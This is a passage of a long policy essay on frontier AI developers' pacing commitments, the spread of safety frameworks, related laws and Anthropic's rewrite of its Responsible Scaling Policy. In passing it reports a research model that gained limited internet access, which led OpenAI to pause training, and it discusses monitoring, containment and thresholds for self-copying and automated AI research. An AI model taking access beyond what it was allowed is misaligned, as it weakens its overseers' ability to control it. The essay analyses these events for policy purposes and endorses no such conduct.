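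The two-week wait has more effect than the six-week delay, mainly because the longer delay happens only once and interrupts only one activity. While the pretraining run is on hold, Anthropic's researchers continue with smaller experiments, and the run can use what they learn. The two-week wait applies to every new model, and each time it keeps the researchers from using the company's best tool. If each generation of models helps to build the next, a delay to one generation also delays its successors, and each new wait adds to the earlier ones. The later of the two milestones is delayed about twice as much as the earlier one, as one would expect if the delays accumulate.

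The estimates also rest on different assumptions about what Anthropic will do. It has already committed to the pretraining delay, but it has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment, and the estimated effect of two to four weeks assumes that it continues the wait for as long as it matters. All of these figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

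Anthropic took these steps without waiting for rivals, although nine months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause, arguing that unilateral commitments made no sense. The pretraining delay is a small exception to that reasoning, since it achieves little and, for the same reason, puts Anthropic at little disadvantage. The release pause is probably harder to sustain, because customers can buy a competitor's newer model in the meantime. The 14-day wait could also become hard to sustain. If rivals put each new model to work immediately, Anthropic will fall slightly further behind with every generation and be more tempted to end the experiment.

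### Whether the incidents did the persuading

Another explanation is that the summer's events frightened the developers and Amodei's arguments made little difference. NPR notes that Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack came out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident as its main argument for embedded evaluators, since testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught something that happened much earlier in development.

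OpenAI's own pauses support this explanation. On 18 August, more than three weeks before Amodei's appeal, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The second pause began eight days after Altman had agreed to slow down, so the new commitment may have made stopping easier, but the incident was the immediate cause.

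OpenAI lost research time in both pauses and did not make either conditional on a competitor stopping too, which is more than Altman's reply to Amodei required. This fits the two-developer model, in which a company that comes to believe racing is dangerous enough will hold back regardless of what its rival does. The pauses are evidence that a developer will give up some advantage, but they are stronger evidence of prudence than of moral persuasion.

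The incidents do less to explain what the companies promised. A break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI a reason to improve its containment and monitoring, which it could have done in private. The idea of letting outsiders work inside the company with employee-like access came from Amodei, and Altman called it a "great idea" and promised it the same day. Microsoft had no publicly known accident of comparable severity when Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators, though Amodei did say that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

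Comparing 2026 with 2023 can't settle the matter, because too much had changed. Accidents had happened, models were far more capable, and legislators were threatening to act. More than a thousand employees had signed a statement on pacing, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning. Amodei was also in a different position from most signatories of the 2023 letter, who had no frontier model to hold back. He ran a leading developer and went first on the one step it could take alone, much as Berg had done with recombinant DNA.

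Amodei said that no incident prompted the pretraining delay in November. If fear from the summer were the only motive, Anthropic's restraint should have weakened as the memory faded, but it grew. By then, though, Amodei had spent eleven weeks publicly urging everyone to slow down, so the company may have been protecting its reputation as well as acting on its principles.

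## How safety practices spread from one developer to another

Long before the September appeal, Anthropic was trying to influence its rivals by example, a strategy Amodei calls the race to the top. One company adopts a responsible practice, and recruits, customers or journalists start to favour the company because of it. Rivals then match the practice to win those people back. When this works, it is indirect moral persuasion, because the rivals' executives don't have to change their own moral views.

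Some safety practices would spread even without ethical motives. Amodei expects rivals to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, but a company may use a competitor's filter against misuse simply because it works. A stronger claim is that reputation can make rivals do things they would otherwise have skipped.

### What recruits tell the companies they turn down

Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always "become much more interested in X". He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

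Amodei has a stake in this claim, because his company was about to sell shares and justifies its existence partly by this effect. He names no practice, rival or date, so nobody can check the story, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. In his favour, a company that cared only about winning recruits wouldn't ask them to tell its rivals how to compete.

Mowshowitz likes the idea but thinks candidates may cite a safety practice just to get the job, because they know Anthropic looks for cultural fit. A rival would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. The practice would still spread, at least until the rival noticed that adopting it hadn't helped.

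Anthropic attracts its rivals' staff. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described a one-sided contest for talent, but the rivals responded with very high pay and strict non-compete agreements, neither of which makes AI safer. The Next Web argues that once every lab can offer millions, a company can stand out only through its mission. It also reports that researchers want computing power, influence over what gets built, and shares before a company goes public. A company losing staff can offer any of these instead of copying a rival's safeguards.

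Customers can also slow the spread of safety practices. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October 2026 that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this to sell against the company. A filter that blocks a legitimate experiment annoys a paying customer, while most of the people it protects have no dealings with Anthropic or the rival.

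### Who published a safety framework, and when

Safety frameworks are a better test than hiring stories because they are public and dated. METR, an organization outside the companies, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September.

The policy centered on if-then commitments. For instance, if a model became capable enough to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter protection against misuse and theft before going further. Four other developers later published policies with the same basic structure. The table gives their first publication dates and the terms in force in late 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares those terms.

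| Developer | First published | What triggers action | What happens if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Capability thresholds, each with required safeguards | Pauses training of equally or more capable models until security is adequate |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | Halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards |
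| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | "Critical Capability Levels" | Decides whether the risk is acceptable, partly by comparison with other companies' security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Stops development |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 | Test scores, such as answering 1 in 20 or more of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in a test | "May" temporarily shut the system down |

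When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, it counted the spread of such policies as a success, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI published its framework three months after the original RSP, which fits imitation well. But DeepMind took eight months, and published only days before the AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised governments that they would produce such frameworks.

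The deadline for the Seoul promise was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework and xAI its draft that month, so the deadline explains their timing far better than anything Anthropic did. Even OpenAI's case has another possible explanation, since large labs under similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar policies in parallel, as the blog post *Two Anthropics* suggests. Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023, a month before OpenAI's framework appeared.

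When the Seoul commitments asked companies to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing thresholds of that kind. Most likely, METR persuaded Anthropic to adopt its proposal, Anthropic showed that a company could do so, and governments then asked other companies to do the same. Most of the twelve companies with frameworks by late 2025 probably adopted them because of that request. Even so, at least six companies that made the Seoul commitments had not published a framework when METR compiled its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

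### What rivals copied and what they left out

METR found that all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine specify when or how often the company will test its models. Eight include a condition for halting development.

These counts show only whether a framework mentions a topic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored 10% or less on the frequency of testing, although METR had found that nine frameworks mentioned it.

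The study also allows a direct test of the race to the top. If companies readily matched each other's best practices, their scores should be close to that of an imaginary company that had adopted all of those practices. Stelling and colleagues calculate that such a company would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the imaginary company scores 75% and the median is 20%. Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain this gap, because appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no new science. Anthropic's original policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023, but more than two years later Anthropic was still the only one of the twelve companies to describe such a position in detail.

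No company scored above 50% on a duty to stop. The frameworks often use discretionary phrases such as "may consider" and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. OpenAI's is clearer than most, since its chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, decides whether to release a model and can accept the remaining risk. No company promised in its framework not to interfere with what outside evaluators find. Companies therefore copied descriptions of danger much more readily than provisions that would let someone else act on them.

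Escape clauses have also spread. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the second version allowed this whenever any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, and DeepMind's accepts security that matches what others apply to comparable models. Such clauses are understandable, since *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes both Anthropic and DeepMind saying that their own precautions achieve much less if others don't take them. But tying a standard to rivals' conduct makes it as easy to lower as to raise. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic also promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they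 are more effective and cost about the same.

The two-developer model roughly predicts this pattern. A company gives up little by publishing thresholds, so a small reputational reward is enough to make it do so. But it would lose market share by stopping, and recruits and journalists would have to care a great deal to make up for that.

### Whether the frameworks changed conduct

The copied documents had some effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards for relevant models, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. If so, a safeguard that annoys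 customers spread without any law requiring that particular measure, which is better evidence for the race to the top than policy documents are.

Safety practices that require a bigger competitive sacrifice are harder to trace from one developer to another. Amodei said that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime it shared them with only a few partners, for defensive security work. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

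OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards that year, but after an accident. In August it was rewriting its framework after the attack on Hugging Face, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September it judged that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said this required stronger safeguards.

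Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. In February, Anthropic had begun publishing regular Risk Reports that explained why it thought proceeding was acceptable. Williams and Freund wrote soon after OpenAI's paper that no other frontier company did this in a structured way. OpenAI may have borrowed from the reports, but its own incidents gave it a more obvious reason to want written safety arguments during training.

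### From voluntary policy to law

Three sets of rules, including laws in California and New York, then made safety frameworks a legal obligation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers thresholds, safeguards, reviews before release and the use of outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

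The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show they meet these duties by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, and may continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The company still makes that judgement first, but the voluntary frameworks mostly lacked or hedged such a duty to stop.

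California instead holds a company to its own framework. Breaking it can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million. Its law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. Companies probably still care more about embarrassment than about the fine, but regulators now have grounds to investigate when a company breaks its promise.

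A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also encourages them to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised the compliance document as weaker and said that nothing in it was binding on models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

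#### Who lobbied for what

Developers had already split in 2024 over SB 1047, a more demanding California bill that would have required outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments that would weaken the bill's enforcement, got some of them, and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

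Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In New York, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

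Anthropic's own record became more complicated in October 2026, when a federal bill it had drafted leaked. In 2025, Amodei had publicly fought an attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal law. The leaked draft included federal rules, but it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted.

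Amodei conceded within days that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. By 30 November he was writing that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Public criticism seems to have changed the company's stated position in about six weeks, though its lobbyists may not be asking for anything different.

#### Preparation or delay

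Voluntary frameworks can delay legislation if companies persuade lawmakers that the industry is already handling the problem. OpenAI's request to Newsom came close to this, since it would have let a voluntary agreement replace state rules. But the timing mostly suggests that the frameworks did not delay legislation. California had a statute two years after the first framework appeared, and Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Because several companies already published frameworks, it was difficult to argue that a legal requirement to publish one was impossible to meet.

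The frameworks also seem to have influenced how much the law required. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required more than companies were already doing, while a bill that required roughly what they were doing passed. One veto is weak evidence, but it suggests that voluntary norms make it easier to pass laws that are about as strict as the norms.

Anthropic expected that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice the evidence was ambiguous, and an if-then commitment does little to persuade others when nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more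 powerful models were available before the results came in.

### Whether a careful entrant speeds up the race

The main objection to the race to the top is that Anthropic also has to compete in the ordinary race to build more capable AI. Amodei admits this. He thinks a leading company can do more to raise other developers' standards, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how developers build it, so a careful company that others copy can reduce the total risk even if it speeds up development somewhat.

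This defence depends on two numbers that nobody has measured: the fraction c by which Anthropic's influence on safety practices cuts the risk of catastrophe, and the fraction a by which the extra speed Anthropic causes raises it. The risk is (1 − c)(1 + a) times what it would have been without Anthropic, which is an improvement only if a is less than c/(1 − c). For example, a 20% cut in risk from better practices can make up for acceleration that raises the risk by up to 25%, while a 5% cut can make up for only a little over 5%.

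Much of the argument is about c. Mowshowitz grants that careful work solves most safety problems in today's systems, but he thinks Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, c is small for the risk that matters most, and inducing rivals to run both races does more harm than good. Stelling and colleagues' scores for the frameworks support part of this criticism, since even the best framework would be a weak basis for stopping a dangerous model.

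Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy and of speeding up the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it complains about and has told investors of a $30 trillion potential market. Calvin listed deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing custom chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they predated his appeal for a slower pace. His reply answers the charge of hypocrisy better than the charge of acceleration, because the computing power has the same effect whenever Anthropic bought it. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

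Anthropic may not need to lead the field to influence other developers. Calvin's list included an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that this was one of the things the company could have handled better, and in November he wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. The history of the frameworks supports him. OpenAI followed Anthropic's example fastest in 2023, when Anthropic was the challenger and OpenAI had the more famous product. If a company can set an example from second place, the wish to influence others is a weaker reason for staying in front, especially for a company that is asking everyone to slow down.

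Some of the criticism is moral. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a coalition statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, which accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing "to build it first". So8res, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), is less sure that building it is always wrong, but argues that anyone who does so because others would do it worse has an even greater duty to change those circumstances. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic of consistently opposing regulation that would slow everyone down. The word "consistently" is no longer accurate, because Amodei's November outline for a law includes speed limits. The October draft left them out because, according to Cimino, some of the ideas on pacing were too new to have been turned into legislative language.

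The most useful testimony for Amodei comes from a critic. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The post objects that Anthropic will have too little time to carry out its plan, which CA23 takes to be reaching the most capable AI it can control, then pausing and spending its lead on alignment research. CA23 predicts that the lead will be less than a month.

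## Promises that developers made in public and later changed

A company gives up almost nothing when it publishes a safety framework. The framework becomes harder to follow later, if a new model is ready before its safeguards are and a competitor is close behind. By then the company may have changed the framework.

### How a public promise binds

If a developer trains a risky model after promising not to, it is breaking its word as well as doing what its rivals do, which gives staff, customers and journalists a reason to punish it. Political scientists call such penalties audience costs. In the two-developer model, they work like m, the value a developer places on holding back.

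Suppose L is 200 and m is 5. The developer holds if its total is at least 14 when its rival holds, or at least 20 when its rival races. If the penalty for breaking a promise is 16, adding m gives a total of 21, and the developer holds whatever its rival does. But a company can usually amend a promise instead of breaking it, so the total should include whichever penalty is smaller. If the penalty for amending is only 6, the total is 11, and the developer amends the promise and races.

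Many promises also lapse if a competitor misbehaves. Under such a promise, the penalty of 16 applies only when the rival holds. The developer then matches its rival, whether the rival holds or races, as in an assurance game.

How much a promise constrains a company depends on five things: what triggers it, what the company must then do, who judges whether the trigger has occurred, who may amend the promise, and what consequences the company faces for breaking it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best case to examine because the company has published every version with a list of changes.

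### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), of September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stricter safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the requirements for them. It also promised to define the tests for each level before training models of the level below.

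Anthropic expected the requirements for ASL-3, the next level up, to be "difficult, binding constraints". It added in a footnote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

The table compares that promise with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has been in force since July 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the company's board.

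| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model's capabilities outrun the safeguards for its level | A model, or the pace of research, crosses a threshold |
| Required action | Pause training or delay release | Carry out the company's own safety plans and report on them; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Who judges | Anthropic, using its own tests | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if the case for proceeding rests largely on rivals' risks |
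| Who may amend | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |
| Penalty for breach | None stated | None stated, though staff can report breaches and Anthropic may publish serious ones |

The required action changed most. The board always had the power to amend the promise to pause, so the promise held only as long as the board chose to keep it.

### Amendments before the rewrite

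Anthropic loosened the policy several times before rewriting it. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also decided that early signs that a model could copy itself and survive unaided would lead to more testing and faster preparation, instead of triggering stricter safeguards as before. Anthropic admitted some small breaches of the first version, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and concluded, among other things, that the policy needed more flexibility. In the announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

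In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level's tests in advance, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it released its first model under ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic's reason for the second change was that the main danger at that level came from many people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, and they were more likely to do so by tricking the model than by stealing it. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the standard easier to meet about a week before having to meet it. When a company sets the standard it has to meet, outsiders can't tell whether it changed the standard to correct a mistake or to avoid a commitment.

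### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved its most demanding safeguards into the second group and said it could not commit to following them on its own.

Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its policy. It also turned the requirement to protect models at the more dangerous levels against theft by state hackers into a recommendation to the industry. Existing safeguards stayed in place. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks from the policy without explaining why. Yet that spring Anthropic held back the general release of its Mythos-class models because of the danger of cyberattacks, so the policy was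 a poor guide to what the company would do.

In exchange Anthropic added three things:

- A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists dated goals for security, alignment and protection against misuse. Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress.
- *Risk Reports*, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. They must explain why the benefits justify the risks.
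- *External review* lets outside experts read a nearly unredacted Risk Report and publish their criticisms. It is compulsory only if a model is "highly capable" and the public report is significantly redacted. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, and reviewers can't block a release.

#### What the appendix on competitors requires

An appendix describes how Anthropic will respond to its competitors in three situations. "Highly capable" here means able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

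- If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that *every* competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
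- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay.

The appendix doesn't cover the most likely situation, a close race where at least one competitor is careless or nobody can tell whether any are, so it doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything in that case.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because evidence about competitors is usually poor. With four rivals, as in the model, Anthropic could be 90% sure of each one and still only 66% sure of all four. Under the old policy it would have kept its strong safeguards when it was this unsure, but now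 it can proceed with the weaker ones.

By July, Anthropic had made four smaller updates, and not all of them weakened the policy. In April it stated that it might pause even when the policy didn't require it, and it gave the Trust power to demand an external review and approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In July it began to require public disclosure of every redaction, but it stopped promising to show the unredacted Risk Report to all regular-clearance staff. The policy now requires that at least 200 employees see it.

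### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It conceded that this had not yet happened. It also thought that some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that nobody could yet achieve the strongest level of security it described, and that doing so would probably take government help. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to reach, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

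Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Under the old policy, admitting that a model was dangerous could force Anthropic to stop, which he said created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He had felt this pressure himself, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

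A promise that takes effect under a certain condition has a serious flaw if the company that made it also judges whether the condition has been met. The heavier the consequence, the stronger the company's temptation to decide that it hasn't. A company can address this by making the consequence milder or by letting someone else judge. Anthropic made the consequence milder, and took only a small step towards outside judgment by allowing outsiders to comment.

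Karnofsky also denied that the race was a prisoner's dilemma. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one of the leaders "as an opportunity rather than a warning". If so, a lone pause would achieve nothing. But he was describing the least cooperative companies. Seven months later, the heads of three rival developers endorsed a slower pace within hours of being asked. Agreeing required little of them, but it suggests that at least some of the leading companies could be persuaded.

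Karnofsky says a promise can also work without being strictly binding. He helped METR develop the idea behind such policies in 2023, and says they were meant to make companies try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set themselves. He thinks an ambitious but achievable goal motivates a company better than an impossible one, much as a runner goes faster chasing a personal best than a world record.

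Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) provides some early evidence for this. The company reports that in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, it built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of succeeding. But meeting this goal didn't require it to delay a model, the situation in which the old promise was supposed to matter.

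### Did Anthropic break its word?

The policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it. Critics complain that people at the company described it as much firmer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's post that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. He wrote that some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state hackers.

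When a critic complained that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reprints the exchange as evidence that the company's staff treated the policy as a real commitment and dismissed people who doubted it. Hubinger answers that he said only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka replies, persuasively, that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

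Anthropic itself also described the policy this way. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of protocols that Anthropic was "unilaterally adopting". The last version before the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still introduced itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Few readers would have guessed from this opening that the body of the policy by then also had a clause letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor didn't match them.

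An outside review on LessWrong of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had earlier called the presentation misleading and predicted that, in practice, Anthropic would not pause to wait for sufficient safeguards.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Critics say that people chose careers partly because of that impression. Karnofsky guesses that this is at least partly true, but is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what to whom. One commenter noted that Amodei, and Karnofsky by marriage, stood to become billionaires when Anthropic sold shares. This is a reason to want someone else to judge Karnofsky's arguments, though it doesn't refute them.

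The charge of misleading people seems to me largely right. Whether Anthropic should have kept the promise is a separate question, and several of the harshest critics side with the company on it. Habryka thinks the old RSP was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still face consequences for having made the promise. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting the change early instead of quietly altering the policy just before a release.

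#### Revising openly, or waiting

The case for open revision is that nobody in 2023 knew what the dangers or the politics of 2026 would look like, and a company that keeps a badly designed promise may protect its reputation at the expense of safety. Williams and Freund describe three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little danger. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why.

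Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke the escape clause. He rejected this partly because staff would have had two conflicting plans, and partly because he expected that invoking the clause would cause no public alarm. Other developers would then have learned that a company can drop its commitments under pressure without consequences.

Still, under the second version, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and campaign for US regulation if it lowered its safeguards. Version 3 keeps part of this requirement. If Anthropic decides that the industry is imposing a high level of risk and goes ahead partly because others would anyway, it must explain in a Risk Report how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to get governments to act. A routine report will attract less attention than an emergency announcement,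 though, so the new requirement is probably a weaker deterrent.

### The threshold arrives

Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic reached one of the points at which the old policy might have stopped it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through three versions of the company's share prospectus. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves.

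Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold by itself. METR had published its own doubts five days earlier. In August Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

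Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 took its definition of this threshold from the highest research threshold in the old policy. Karnofsky had written that declaring a model to be over that threshold would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and might have used the old policy's escape clause. Still, without the rewrite, Anthropic would have had to decide in 2026 whether to pause or slow down alone.

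This episode offers evidence for both sides. Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about danger once admitting it no longer meant having to stop, and Anthropic did declare that the threshold had been met. It did so even though it had narrowed the definition in July, which would have made it easier to say the threshold had not been met. The critics can reply that the declaration had little visible effect. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic also made the disclosure in a document where misleading investors is illegal, so the law may explain its honesty as much as the new policy does.

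Three weeks later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. None of the company's own plans for this threshold requires a delay, so Anthropic voluntarily did a small part of what it had once promised to do. In the same essay, Amodei made a much larger promise. He believes that AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But this promise takes effect only if the company's own beliefs change, which nobody else can observe.

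### Clauses about competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

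Google DeepMind's framework has no such trigger, but the company says whether it adopts its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This fits the report in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the heads of both companies had recently suggested that no single developer could slow down without regulation.

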